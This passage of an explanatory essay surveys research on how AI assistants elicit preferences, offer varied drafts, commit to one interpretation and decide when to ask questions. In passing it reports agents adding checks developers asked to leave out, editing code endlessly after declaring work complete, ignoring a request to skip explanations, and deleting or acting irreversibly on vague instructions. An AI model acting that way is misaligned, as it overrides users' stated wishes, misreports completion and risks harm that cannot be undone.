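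The options a system shows can steer people. In the web page study, 79% of the preferences people expressed in response to prompts were chosen from the system's alternatives. In the picture study, people chose "Other" in only 4.6% of their answers, and 46 of the 64 participants never chose it. This may be because the options were good, but choosing "Other" also required typing. Wen and colleagues warn that the model behind the options may have cultural and aesthetic biases, which users are unlikely to notice if they share them.

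Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's questions steered people's preferences and found no evidence that they did. People who had answered the questions judged the new examples much as people who had written descriptions did. This is reassuring about brief questioning, but the study compared group averages, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. Writing a description may also have shaped people's preferences. The result may not extend to tasks like writing a card, because people probably have firmer views on stealing bread than on the closing line of a card that hasn't been written.

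A stronger test would randomly assign people to assistants that open with different sets of options, then have them choose among new cards a week later without help. If people who were first shown jokes still preferred funnier cards, the assistant would have changed their taste, not just helped them express it.

### What would respect the user's authorship?

Requiring that users end up wanting the same card whatever the assistant shows them would be too strict, because a constructed preference depends on how it was formed. This is also true of preferences people form with advice from friends and editors. Slovic discusses a similar problem in medicine, raised by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor can't just give them the facts and leave the decision to them. MacLean argues that the doctor should help construct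 the preference consciously but without dominating the patient, though he offers no simple rules for this.

Slovic also quotes a comparison from work with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein, who wanted researchers surveying people about the environment to act as architects of those people's values rather than as archaeologists. An architect's client can see the plans, object to them and ask for something else. By that standard, an assistant respects the user's authorship if the user can see which choices it has made, has a real chance to choose differently, and can give their own reason for the result. The user who laughs at the snoring line and says "Yes, because he always denies it" has made the joke their own, which a user who just clicks on the first option has not done.

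Some ways to help are easy to build. The picture system listed the preferences it had recorded and let people edit them, and one participant said this helped them see that the AI had understood. Some participants also wanted to skip questions or go back. Users should be able to do this because they may want to abandon a preference they have just formed. An assistant can also ask what users have in mind before showing any options, so that their own ideas can come first, but it should let them say "no idea" and move on.

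Offering alternatives can involve users more, but it can also make them dissatisfied with something they would have accepted. In the web page study, the prompts made one participant more involved, but that person said that without the alternatives, "I would probably have been satisfied and just used it." For someone with no preference about a card and ten minutes to post it, the added involvement would not justify the dissatisfaction.

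The assistant should also be careful about which preferences it remembers. Kim, Min and colleagues found no sign that people made the same design choices from one session to the next, although only six pairs of choices were similar enough to compare. One participant chose a weekly calendar for one page and a list of badges for another. People were more consistent in how they felt about being asked. How welcome they found the system's prompts in the first two sessions predicted how welcome they found them in the third. With only twelve participants, this is tentative, but it suggests that "likes to see alternatives" may be safer to carry over to the next request than "likes calendars". If a user picks the snoring joke over two tender openings, the assistant has learned which of three lines they preferred for this card. If it records that they like funny cards, it treats one choice as a lasting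 preference and might stop offering tender ones.

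## When do several options help, and why are they often too alike?

A user who picks one of three openings for a card doesn't have to describe what they like. Seeing several drafts can also make it easier to criticise them. *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010) cites a study in which people were more critical when they saw alternative prototypes. Those who saw only one held back harsh comments because they didn't want to offend its designer.

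Dow and colleagues tested whether working on several ideas at once also leads to better results. They asked 33 people, none of them professional designers, to make a web advertisement for a student-run design magazine. Everyone made five trial versions and a final one, with the same amount of time and feedback. One group worked serially, getting feedback after each version, while the other worked in parallel, making three versions before getting any feedback and then two more.

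| | Parallel | Serial |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million times the final advertisement appeared | 445.0 | 397.9 |
| Expert rating of the final advertisement (out of 50) | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Similarity of each person's versions (7 = very similar) | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Gain in confidence (on a 20-point scale) | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| People who found the feedback negative | 0 of 16 | 8 of 17 |

All five differences are statistically significant. But people whose versions varied more did not reliably get more clicks or higher ratings, so variety alone may not explain the better results. Dow and colleagues suggest that people learned more by comparing feedback on several versions, and that they took criticism less personally when it wasn't about their only idea. One person in the serial group said they had "pretty much stuck with the same idea". A later study of engineers, *Comparing parallel and iterative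 prototyping strategies during engineering design*, also found that parallel work led to better designs, although participants seemed largely unaware of the benefit.

In both studies, people made the prototypes themselves. A user who receives three drafts from an assistant can compare them but doesn't learn from making them, so the benefit may be smaller.

### When do more options hurt?

The best-known evidence against offering more options comes from a tasting table in a California grocery shop. In 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported that 60% of passing shoppers stopped when the table held 24 jams, and 40% when it held six. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

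Psychologists call this choice overload, and later experiments often failed to find it. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero. The results varied a lot, so more options may have helped in some experiments and hurt in others. The researchers could not identify conditions that reliably produce overload. According to Science 2.0, they found that more options helped especially when people already had clear preferences.

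In another meta-analysis, published in 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman had more success predicting overload. They found it more likely when the options are hard to compare, the decision itself is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they have to choose rather than just browse.

This is a problem for an assistant because users who are unsure what they want also have the most to learn from seeing different drafts. But the jam study compared 24 options with six, and an assistant might offer only three, so the evidence gives little reason to worry about offering three opening lines. Three two-page travel plans that differ in route, pace, hotels and price are much harder to compare. An assistant could instead describe each plan in a sentence and write out only the one the user picks.

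### How good is a set of drafts?

As Viappiani and Boutilier pointed out for products, the options with the highest individual ratings don't always make the best set. Suppose 60% of users want a tender card and 40% want a joke, and they rate three drafts out of 10:

| Draft | Users who want tenderness | Users who want a joke | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender card A | 9 | 3 | 6.6 |
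| Tender card B | 8 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Joke card | 2 | 9 | 4.8 |

Each user needs only one card, so a set is worth as much to them as the best card in it. Averaging over users gives a score for the whole set:

set score = Σ *p*(*u*) × max *v*(*d*, *u*)

Here, *p*(*u*) is the share of users of kind *u*, *v*(*d*, *u*) is the value of draft *d* to them, and "max" is the highest value among the drafts in the set. The formula gives the expected value of showing the drafts, before subtracting the effort of reading them.

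| Set | Average draft | Set score |
|---|---|---|
| Both tender cards | 6.5 | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.0 |
| Tender card A and the joke card | 5.7 | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.0 |

Rewarding the average draft would train the assistant to offer two tender cards, whereas rewarding the set would train it to include the joke, even though the joke has the lowest average rating. But a different draft also has to be good. If even people who wanted a joke gave this one a 3, adding it to tender card A would leave the set score at 6.6, the same as for the tender card alone.

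To calculate this score, a developer needs to know how different kinds of users would rate each draft. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 people to compare each of 500 pairs of replies to open-ended requests, and they often disagreed about which was better. Reward models and model judges matched people's average ratings less well for the replies people disagreed about most. A single quality score is therefore less reliable when people disagree, which is also when a varied set would be most useful.

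Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, score a series of replies in a way that doesn't require separate ratings from each kind of user. They count two replies as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same. The score for *k* replies is:

utility = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*^*k*) × Σ *p*^(*i* − 1) × *new*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ

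- *u*ᵢ is the quality of reply *i*, from 1 to 10.
- *new*ᵢ is 1 if the reply differs from all the earlier ones and 0 if it doesn't.
- *p* is the chance that the user will ask for another reply, which the researchers set at 0.8. Later replies therefore count for less.
- The fraction at the front keeps the total on a 10-point scale.

Three replies, each rated 8 for quality, score 8.0 as a set if they all differ, 5.4 if the second repeats the first, and 3.3 if all three are alike. But the quality ratings come from one reward model, so a joke can raise the score by being new, without any evidence that some users want a joke.

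### How alike are a model's replies?

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues sent 1,100 requests to 20 models, ten times each. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 different replies out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Smaller models often varied more. Llama 3.2 1B reached 6.74, but its lower-quality replies gave it a lower utility score than GPT-4o. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to name a dappled-grey filly, its suggestions included "Silver Mist", "Silvermist" and "Luna Mist". People suggested "Jumpy", "Oolong" and "Greg".

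Jiang and colleagues collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity by comparing the replies' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Replies from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, so asking several assistants may add less variety than a user would expect. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

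*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that these figures overstate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity between replies to unrelated requests, about 0.1. But replies to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of about 0.7 between such replies, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8. The original pairs were above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains after this correction.

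Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time and counted the ideas directly. The models compared time to a river in 80.5% of the 750 replies. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and people have been comparing it to a river since Heraclitus. The study had no matched sample of human answers, so the result can't show whether models are less varied than people. *NoveltyBench* does include a small human comparison, in which eight of its authors gave more varied answers than most of the models.

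These studies mostly measured separate replies to the same request, which can understate how much variety a model can produce. An assistant that offers several options can write them all in one reply and make each one differ from those before it. In 132 of the 750 replies that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, the model offered several metaphors for time although the request was for one. Most of these replies came from five of the models. Of the 37 things that models compared time to, 26 appeared only in replies with several metaphors. In *NoveltyBench*, three models roughly matched the variety of the human answers when they could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one.

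### Why do models repeat themselves?

One proposed cause is that the people who rate replies for training prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and add it to the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α × log π_ref(*y* | *x*) + ε(*x*)

The first term is how good reply *y* to request *x* really is. π_ref is the probability that the original model would write that reply, which measures how typical the reply is, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good replies gets the higher reward.

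Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible result for a group of equally good replies is:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the original model writes one of three equally good openings, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 5, training changes these to about 92%, 7% and 1%. The model now almost always writes the first opening, even though it is no better than the others.

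To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of replies that had been rated equally correct. They estimated α at 0.57 with one original model and 0.65 with another, so people tended to rate the more typical reply as more helpful. But equally correct replies can differ in quality. Typical replies may also be clearer, which would explain some of the preference.

The examples that models imitate can also make their answers less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. One version learned from examples written by just two other models and lost 62% of the original variety in meaning at that stage. Training that version further on examples from more sources reduced the loss to 38%. Preference training then removed another 23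 percentage points. Even a small group of examples can cause repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Some of the lost variety may not be worth keeping. For each story prompt, the original Olmo 3 model wrote the equivalent of 6.9 different stories in 16 attempts, and the fully trained versions wrote about 2.6. But a model judge preferred their stories to the original's more than 97% of the time. Versions that skipped the imitation and preference stages kept nearly all the variety and beat the original only about half the time.

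The trained models' wording became more varied even as their stories became more alike. In one version's stories, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A user who asks this model for three stories might get the same story worded in three different ways.

### Asking for varied answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs only a different prompt:

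1. Ask the model for five replies at once.
2. Ask it to give each reply a probability.
3. To get more unusual replies, ask only for those with a probability below a limit, such as 0.10.

The idea is that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a range of jokes with probabilities gives a typical range. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) illustrates the difference with a test in which a model should have answered "5" in 70% of trials and "4" in the rest, but answered "5" all 200 times.

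Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as separate requests did, as measured with embeddings. When one model had to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye", it wrote three times about a woman called Elara who had left her partner. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapsed in the middle of a song. People also rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

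| | Separate requests | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced most of the improvement for jokes but very little of it for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the probabilities matter much. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers when asked to list up to 100, and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. With another version of the prompt, the two methods were almost equal. An assistant can therefore start with a plain list and add probabilities if the drafts are too alike.

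Verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat in smaller models and less in larger ones. A variant that had the model reason first improved quality in the larger models. But an unlikely reply may be one that no user wants, so the assistant still has to choose which of the five replies to show.

Telling a model to be original helps less than embedding-based measures of variety suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five such prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised variety as measured with embeddings. With the strongest prompts, the share of replies that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding replies whose idea was unclear. But the number of different ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

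Another method, Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought*, has the model write a random string of characters and then work out its answer from the string. Sakana AI reports that this beat other approaches on *NoveltyBench*.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't solve the problem only by changing how they use a trained model. But the only change they tested was switching off the reasoning the model does before it answers. That doesn't rule out better prompts, which clearly helped in the other studies.

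### Training models to vary their answers

Developers can also reward good replies for being different. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) changed a common training method that uses pairs of replies to make a model more likely to write the preferred reply and less likely to write the other. They gave more weight to good replies that differed more from the others to the same prompt. The Decoder reports that the trained models' texts were 23% more varied, while their quality fell by 5%, as measured by a reward model based on Reddit. When GPT-4o continued a story from "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now", it wrote mostly about nervous new rulers. A smaller model trained with the new method also wrote about bear princes and an underwater kingdom.

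In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add a reward for variety to reinforcement learning. The model writes eight replies to each request, and a second model groups those that mean the same thing. The reward for each reply is its quality multiplied by the share of the other replies that differ from it, so a worthless reply earns nothing, however unusual it is. Suppose the model writes four equally good jokes about programming, and two of them make the same pun on "bug". Each pun differs from two of the other three jokes, so it earns two thirds as much as each of the remaining two jokes.

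| Llama 3.1 8B | Different replies out of 10 | Wins against a reference model, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Trained on quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Trained on quality × difference | 5.49 | 55.2% |

The combined reward improved both variety and quality, possibly because the model tried more approaches during training. But one of the paper's examples suggests a drawback. A user asked a larger model for one shop that sells leather wallets and said they didn't need its "whole thought process". Before training, the model answered "Amazon" four times. Afterwards, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once, and Bellroy twice, each time with a long explanation the user had asked it to leave out.

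More varied replies also don't help every user. Someone who sees only one card doesn't benefit if another user would get a different one. If tender cards suit most people, more variety may make that person less likely to get a card they like. The training is more useful if the assistant shows several replies together.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) scores a group of replies as a whole. It treats each reply's embedding as an arrow and measures the volume that the arrows span. If two replies mean nearly the same thing, their arrows point in almost the same direction, so the second adds very little volume. The researchers report more variety in meaning with no loss of quality.

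However, a model can learn to vary what the measure detects while repeating everything else. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined how stories open and how their emotions rise and fall, and found that even models trained to preserve variety kept repeating the same patterns. If three stories all begin with a character waking up and end with a reconciliation, an embedding model might still rate them as varied because they are set in a palace, a submarine and a bakery, but a user who dislikes neat endings would reject all three.

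### Planning how the drafts will differ

An assistant can avoid some of this sameness by deciding how the drafts will differ before it writes them. SimpleStrat, a method described in the Berkeley thesis *Mitigating Post-Training Effects on Generative Diversity in Language Models*, has a language model divide the possible answers into groups and then draws answers from different groups. For a Valentine's card, the assistant might do this:

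1. List what could vary, such as the tone, the subject, the length and whether the card rhymes.
2. Cross out anything the user has already settled. If they asked for four lines, every draft should have four lines.
3. Choose the feature most likely to decide whether the user likes the card, which is probably the tone.
4. Write one draft for each of several clearly different tones.

The other features should stay the same, as in Wen and colleagues' sample images, so that the user's choice shows which tone they prefer. But if the drafts differ only in tone, they can't help a user who cares more about the subject. A first set could differ in tone, and a second could keep the chosen tone and try different subjects. A user in a hurry might do better with a single set that varies both, though their choice would be harder to interpret.

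Before showing the drafts, the assistant can apply the test from *NoveltyBench* to each pair by asking whether someone who had read one would benefit from seeing the other. "Coming home to you is the best part of my day" and "My favourite moment is walking through our door to you" fail, because almost anyone who found the first too sentimental would feel the same about the second. The assistant should replace one of them with something like "You snore like a tractor and I would marry you again tomorrow."

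## When should an assistant commit to one interpretation?

Even when all three drafts are good, the user still has to read them and choose one. Some users would rather the assistant chose for them and gave them one finished card.

### Reasons to choose for the user

The best-supported reason for committing to one interpretation is that most wrong guesses are easy to correct. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, assistants that edit files and run commands. They used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, often by choosing a plausible reading of a vague request. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the reader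 scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages. Of all the episodes, 90.5% led only to wasted effort or lost trust, and 0.07% caused damage that was hard to reverse.

These figures leave out developers who fixed the work themselves without saying so. Few episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91% of those that did, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected.

Questions cause the most delay when the user is away. If an assistant stops two minutes into a two-hour job to ask about a colour scheme, the user may come back to find nothing done. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tasks with details missing and varied what they told it about the user. When they said the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts and scored 25.6 points higher than it did without questions. When they described the user as a busy executive,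 it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. It kept about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions, so the questions it dropped were probably the less useful ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, also warns that excess questions can waste people's effort without improving the result.

A user may also have left the choice to the assistant on purpose. If they say "Surprise me," asking "Funny or romantic?" hands the choice back to them. In the roughly 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. But Anthropic included "what counts as done" in the decisions about what to do, so these users mostly kept control of the standard of success. The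 figures also don't distinguish decisions people meant to leave to Claude from those they never thought about.

Sometimes the assistant can settle the question from the surrounding material. If the user has pasted in last year's card, which rhymed and teased the husband about his golf, the assistant has a good idea of what they like. Anthropic distinguishes gaps an agent can fill by research from questions of preference that only the user can settle. An old card falls between the two, because it is evidence of a preference but the user may want something different this time.

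The last reason is that one strong idea may make better creative work than a compromise. An assistant that asks about tone, subject, rhyme and length could follow every answer and still write a bland card. If it builds the whole card around the snoring, the last line can complete what the first set up. This is plausible, but neither Dow and colleagues' experiment with advertisements nor Dorst and Cross's study of designers tested it. It is also a better reason to avoid blending ideas than to avoid offering options, since an assistant can write two drafts that each follow a single idea.

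### How to commit well

For the card, the assistant should first look for clues in what the user has already said, such as a remark that their husband can't stand sentiment. It can then write the card and add, "I kept it light and left out the snoring in case his mother reads it. I can put it back in." The user can correct either choice in a few words.

A longer task involves more choices, and a note listing thirty of them would be as tiring as thirty questions. Pu and colleagues used a score that could help an assistant decide which to mention:

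priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Criticality is how likely the task is to fail without a detail, and guessability is how easily an agent can infer it. Each is 0, 0.5 or 1. Pu and colleagues used the score to find details worth removing from a task, but an assistant could use it to find assumptions worth naming. Suppose a user writes, "Make a website for my pottery studio", and attaches some photos and a timetable of classes. The scores here are made up:

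| Detail left open | Criticality | Guessability | Priority | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The price of a class | 1 | 0 | 1 | Leave a marked gap and ask |
| Whether the site should fill classes or sell pots | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Assume classes, because of the timetable, and say so |
| A plain or playful style | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Choose a style that suits the photos and show a sample |
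| The shape of the buttons | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Choose and say nothing |

The assistant should build the home page first, using a real photo and a real class. If the potter hates the style, the assistant has to redo only one page instead of ten. A written plan shows structure better than a single page does. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, for example, the agent shows its whole plan before it starts, and the user can edit or approve it. The assistant could send the potter a list of pages along with the finished home page.

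The assistant can also make changes easy by keeping the colours and fonts in one file, saving a copy before each round of changes, and working on a private preview of the site.

The assistant should also say when it will consider the work finished. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Chattopadhyay (2026) kept asking two coding agents to improve code, even once it was as clean as it would get. All five models tested kept editing, some after declaring the job complete, and one rewrote the equivalent of 31 times the original code before it first stopped. The repeated requests partly explain this. If the assistant tells the potter that the site will be finished once a visitor can find a class and book it, the potter has a standard to accept or change.

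### How often do agents stop to ask?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works between one user message and the next, a period it calls a turn. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to let the user choose between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%).

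New users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it work without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They seem to have learned to let the agent commit, watch what it does and step in when it goes wrong.

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) found the reverse in sessions that open-source developers had made public. Claude Code asked in about 3% of turns, and people interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Developers who publish their sessions may be unusual, and Anthropic had Claude classify its own stops, but neither clearly explains the difference. In *SWE-chat*, people also pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.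 Many of these complaints were about faulty code, so they don't show how many questions the agent should have asked.

### Do questions rescue underspecified tasks?

Pu and colleagues removed one or two details from tasks and compared agents that could ask questions with agents that could not. A simulated user who knew the missing details answered questions about them. A task counted as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts.

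| Task | Model | Full instructions | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Using software tools | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Office work | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% | 48% |
| Repairing code | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
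| Repairing code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |

The scores are 100% because the researchers kept only tasks that these models could complete. Sonnet gained nothing from asking questions when repairing code, but it hardly asked any. It may not have needed many, because agents could reliably work out the missing detail in 35 of the 100 code tasks. An assistant often has less reason to ask when it can look through the project for details missing from the request.

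*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 48 computer tasks, each with its goal, context or rules made vague or left out. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate. It assumes an agent that asked would have done as well as it did with full instructions.

| What the request lacked | Finished the task | Finished it within the rules | Estimate if someone had answered |
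|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| A clear goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Any stated goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Key context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Clear rules | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Any stated rules | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The zero is harsh, because the agents failed for breaking rules nobody had told them. But it shows why this gap is easy to miss. An agent that doesn't know about a rule can finish the job and think it went well, while an agent without a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask. The same could happen with the wedding toast if the user forgets to say that it shouldn't mention the groom's first marriage. Stating assumptions helps only with problems the assistant has thought of, so showing the user an early draft is a useful second check.

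The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, also affected how often agents asked. Agents asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs with one harness and in roughly 9% to 11% with the other three.

All these tasks had results that a program could check. The experiments are strong evidence for asking about missing facts and rules, but they don't show that an assistant should stop to ask whether a website ought to be playful.

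### Taste and actions that cannot be undone

An assistant can commit to a playful home page without asking, because the potter can reject it. The potter can't take back an email to 400 customers, so the assistant should ask before it sends a message, and also before it spends money, deletes the old site or publishes the new one. OpenAI likewise wants its models to favour reversible actions when they fill in details. These questions need not be frequent, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible.

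On their own, agents don't reliably hold back when a mistake would do more harm. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 2,208 instructions for maintaining software systems, such as deleting old files. The agents acted 65.5% of the time when a mistake would have stayed contained, and 64.0% of the time when it would have spread to other people and been impossible to undo. How precisely the instruction named its target mattered more. When it named the exact target, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest targets.

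Ji and colleagues tested mainly small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and turned off the permission requests that normally protect users. The best current agents may be more careful.

The agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not steadily more as the user's intention did. At the vaguest level of intention, they asked fewer than at the level before. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that an unclear target suggests an obvious question, "Which one?", while a vague intention gives the agent nothing specific to ask about. If so, agents may be worst at asking about intention, which is what creative requests leave out.

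A product can require confirmation for a short list of irreversible actions instead of relying on the model's judgement. However, Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests for permission. Someone who has just approved a font, a margin and a shade of blue may approve an email to 400 customers without reading it. An assistant that settles matters of taste itself therefore also makes users more likely to pay attention to its important questions.

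### The first draft can narrow the user's ideas

A draft can influence what a user thinks about even after they delete it. For example, someone writing a card to their partner might have written about the year they nearly separated, but after reading a polished draft about coffee, they start thinking about coffee instead.

Designers call this fixation. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), people designed an avatar for a chatbot. According to *Inkspire* (2025), a paper about an AI sketching tool, those who used an AI image generator had fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those who used image search or worked without help. Their prompts may partly explain this, since in 44% of cases the prompts led to images resembling an example design from the researchers. Some people also copied the AI's images.

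Writers seem to have a similar problem. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who used a language model from the start had ideas closer to the model's than people who first thought on their own (average similarity 0.90 versus 0.65). The first group also wrote fewer supporting ideas (3.9 versus 5.6), though this difference narrowly missed significance. The variety of ideas did not differ significantly between the groups. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people writing with AI moved from asking "What do I think about this?" to "Do I agree with this ..."

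*Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) argues that succeeding at the immediate writing task can end the thinking that writing would otherwise prompt. On this view, a good first card could do more harm than a bad one, because it gives the user no reason to keep looking.

These experiments compared people who saw AI's ideas early with people who saw them later or not at all. They didn't compare one draft with three, or a polished draft with a rough one, so they are a reason for caution about offering several options as well as about offering one. They most clearly support asking for the user's own ideas first, at least when the user is still working out what to say. Fixation on the AI's ideas hardly matters if the user wants any decent card in time for the post.

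### Who pays for the default?

Suppose 60% of users want a tender card and 40% want a joke. An assistant that always writes a tender card pleases most people, and correcting it takes little effort on average. But the same 40% of users have to correct it every time. Trying another assistant may not help them much, because Jiang and colleagues found that different models tend to write similar things.

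Some defaults also make assumptions about who the user is. If most people who ask for a card for their husband are women, an assistant might sign it "Your loving wife". A man who asked for the card can fix that in a second, but he may mind it much more than a joke he doesn't find funny. The assistant can avoid guessing by leaving the signature blank, which doesn't make the card worse for anyone.

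Agents sometimes follow their usual habits even when a user has explicitly asked for something else. Tang and colleagues found this in 2.4% of the episodes they studied. For example, some agents added extra checks to scripts that developers had asked them to keep minimal.

### Can an assistant infer taste from past conversations?

If an assistant remembers people's preferences, the 40% could avoid correcting it every time. Memory works best for preferences that people have stated, such as a dislike of sentiment. Forgetting also causes problems. Tang and colleagues traced 4.3% of their episodes to agents that forgot something from earlier, such as a design the developer had already chosen.

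The evidence for inferring a user's unstated tastes is much weaker. Kim, Min and colleagues made only a few comparisons and found no sign that design choices carry over between sessions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant learned from examples, but those examples came from other users, so its success doesn't show that a person's past choices predict their next one.

If 60% of users choose the tender card, an assistant that always guesses "tender" is right 60% of the time. For memory to be useful, an assistant that guesses from each user's history has to be right more often than that, and by enough to make up for the times when a wrong guess feels presumptuous.

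A user who once asked how couples divide a house after a divorce may be startled if the assistant drafts a card that apologises for a difficult year. They might have been asking for a friend. Even a correct guess could be unwelcome if their husband is looking at the screen. The assistant could avoid claiming that the year was perfect, and not mention any trouble unless the user does.

When a preference is less sensitive, the assistant can say what it remembered, for example, "I kept it funny because you told me he can't stand sentiment." The user can then reply that this is their twentieth Valentine's Day together and ask for some sentiment anyway.

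## How can simulated users train an assistant to ask and to offer options?

The training program gives a simulated user a goal that the assistant can't see, so the program can measure whether asking a question helped. For the Valentine's card, the goal might be a funny card that mentions the coffee and leaves out the snoring. The assistant sees only the request, talks to the simulated user and writes a card, which the program compares with the goal. Asking a question adds no reward by itself, but it raises the reward if the answer leads to a better card.

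Since 2024, researchers have built at least seven training methods on this idea and tested them on small open models with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models are much less capable than the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The methods differ mainly in what the simulated user knows and can say.

### Scoring what follows a question

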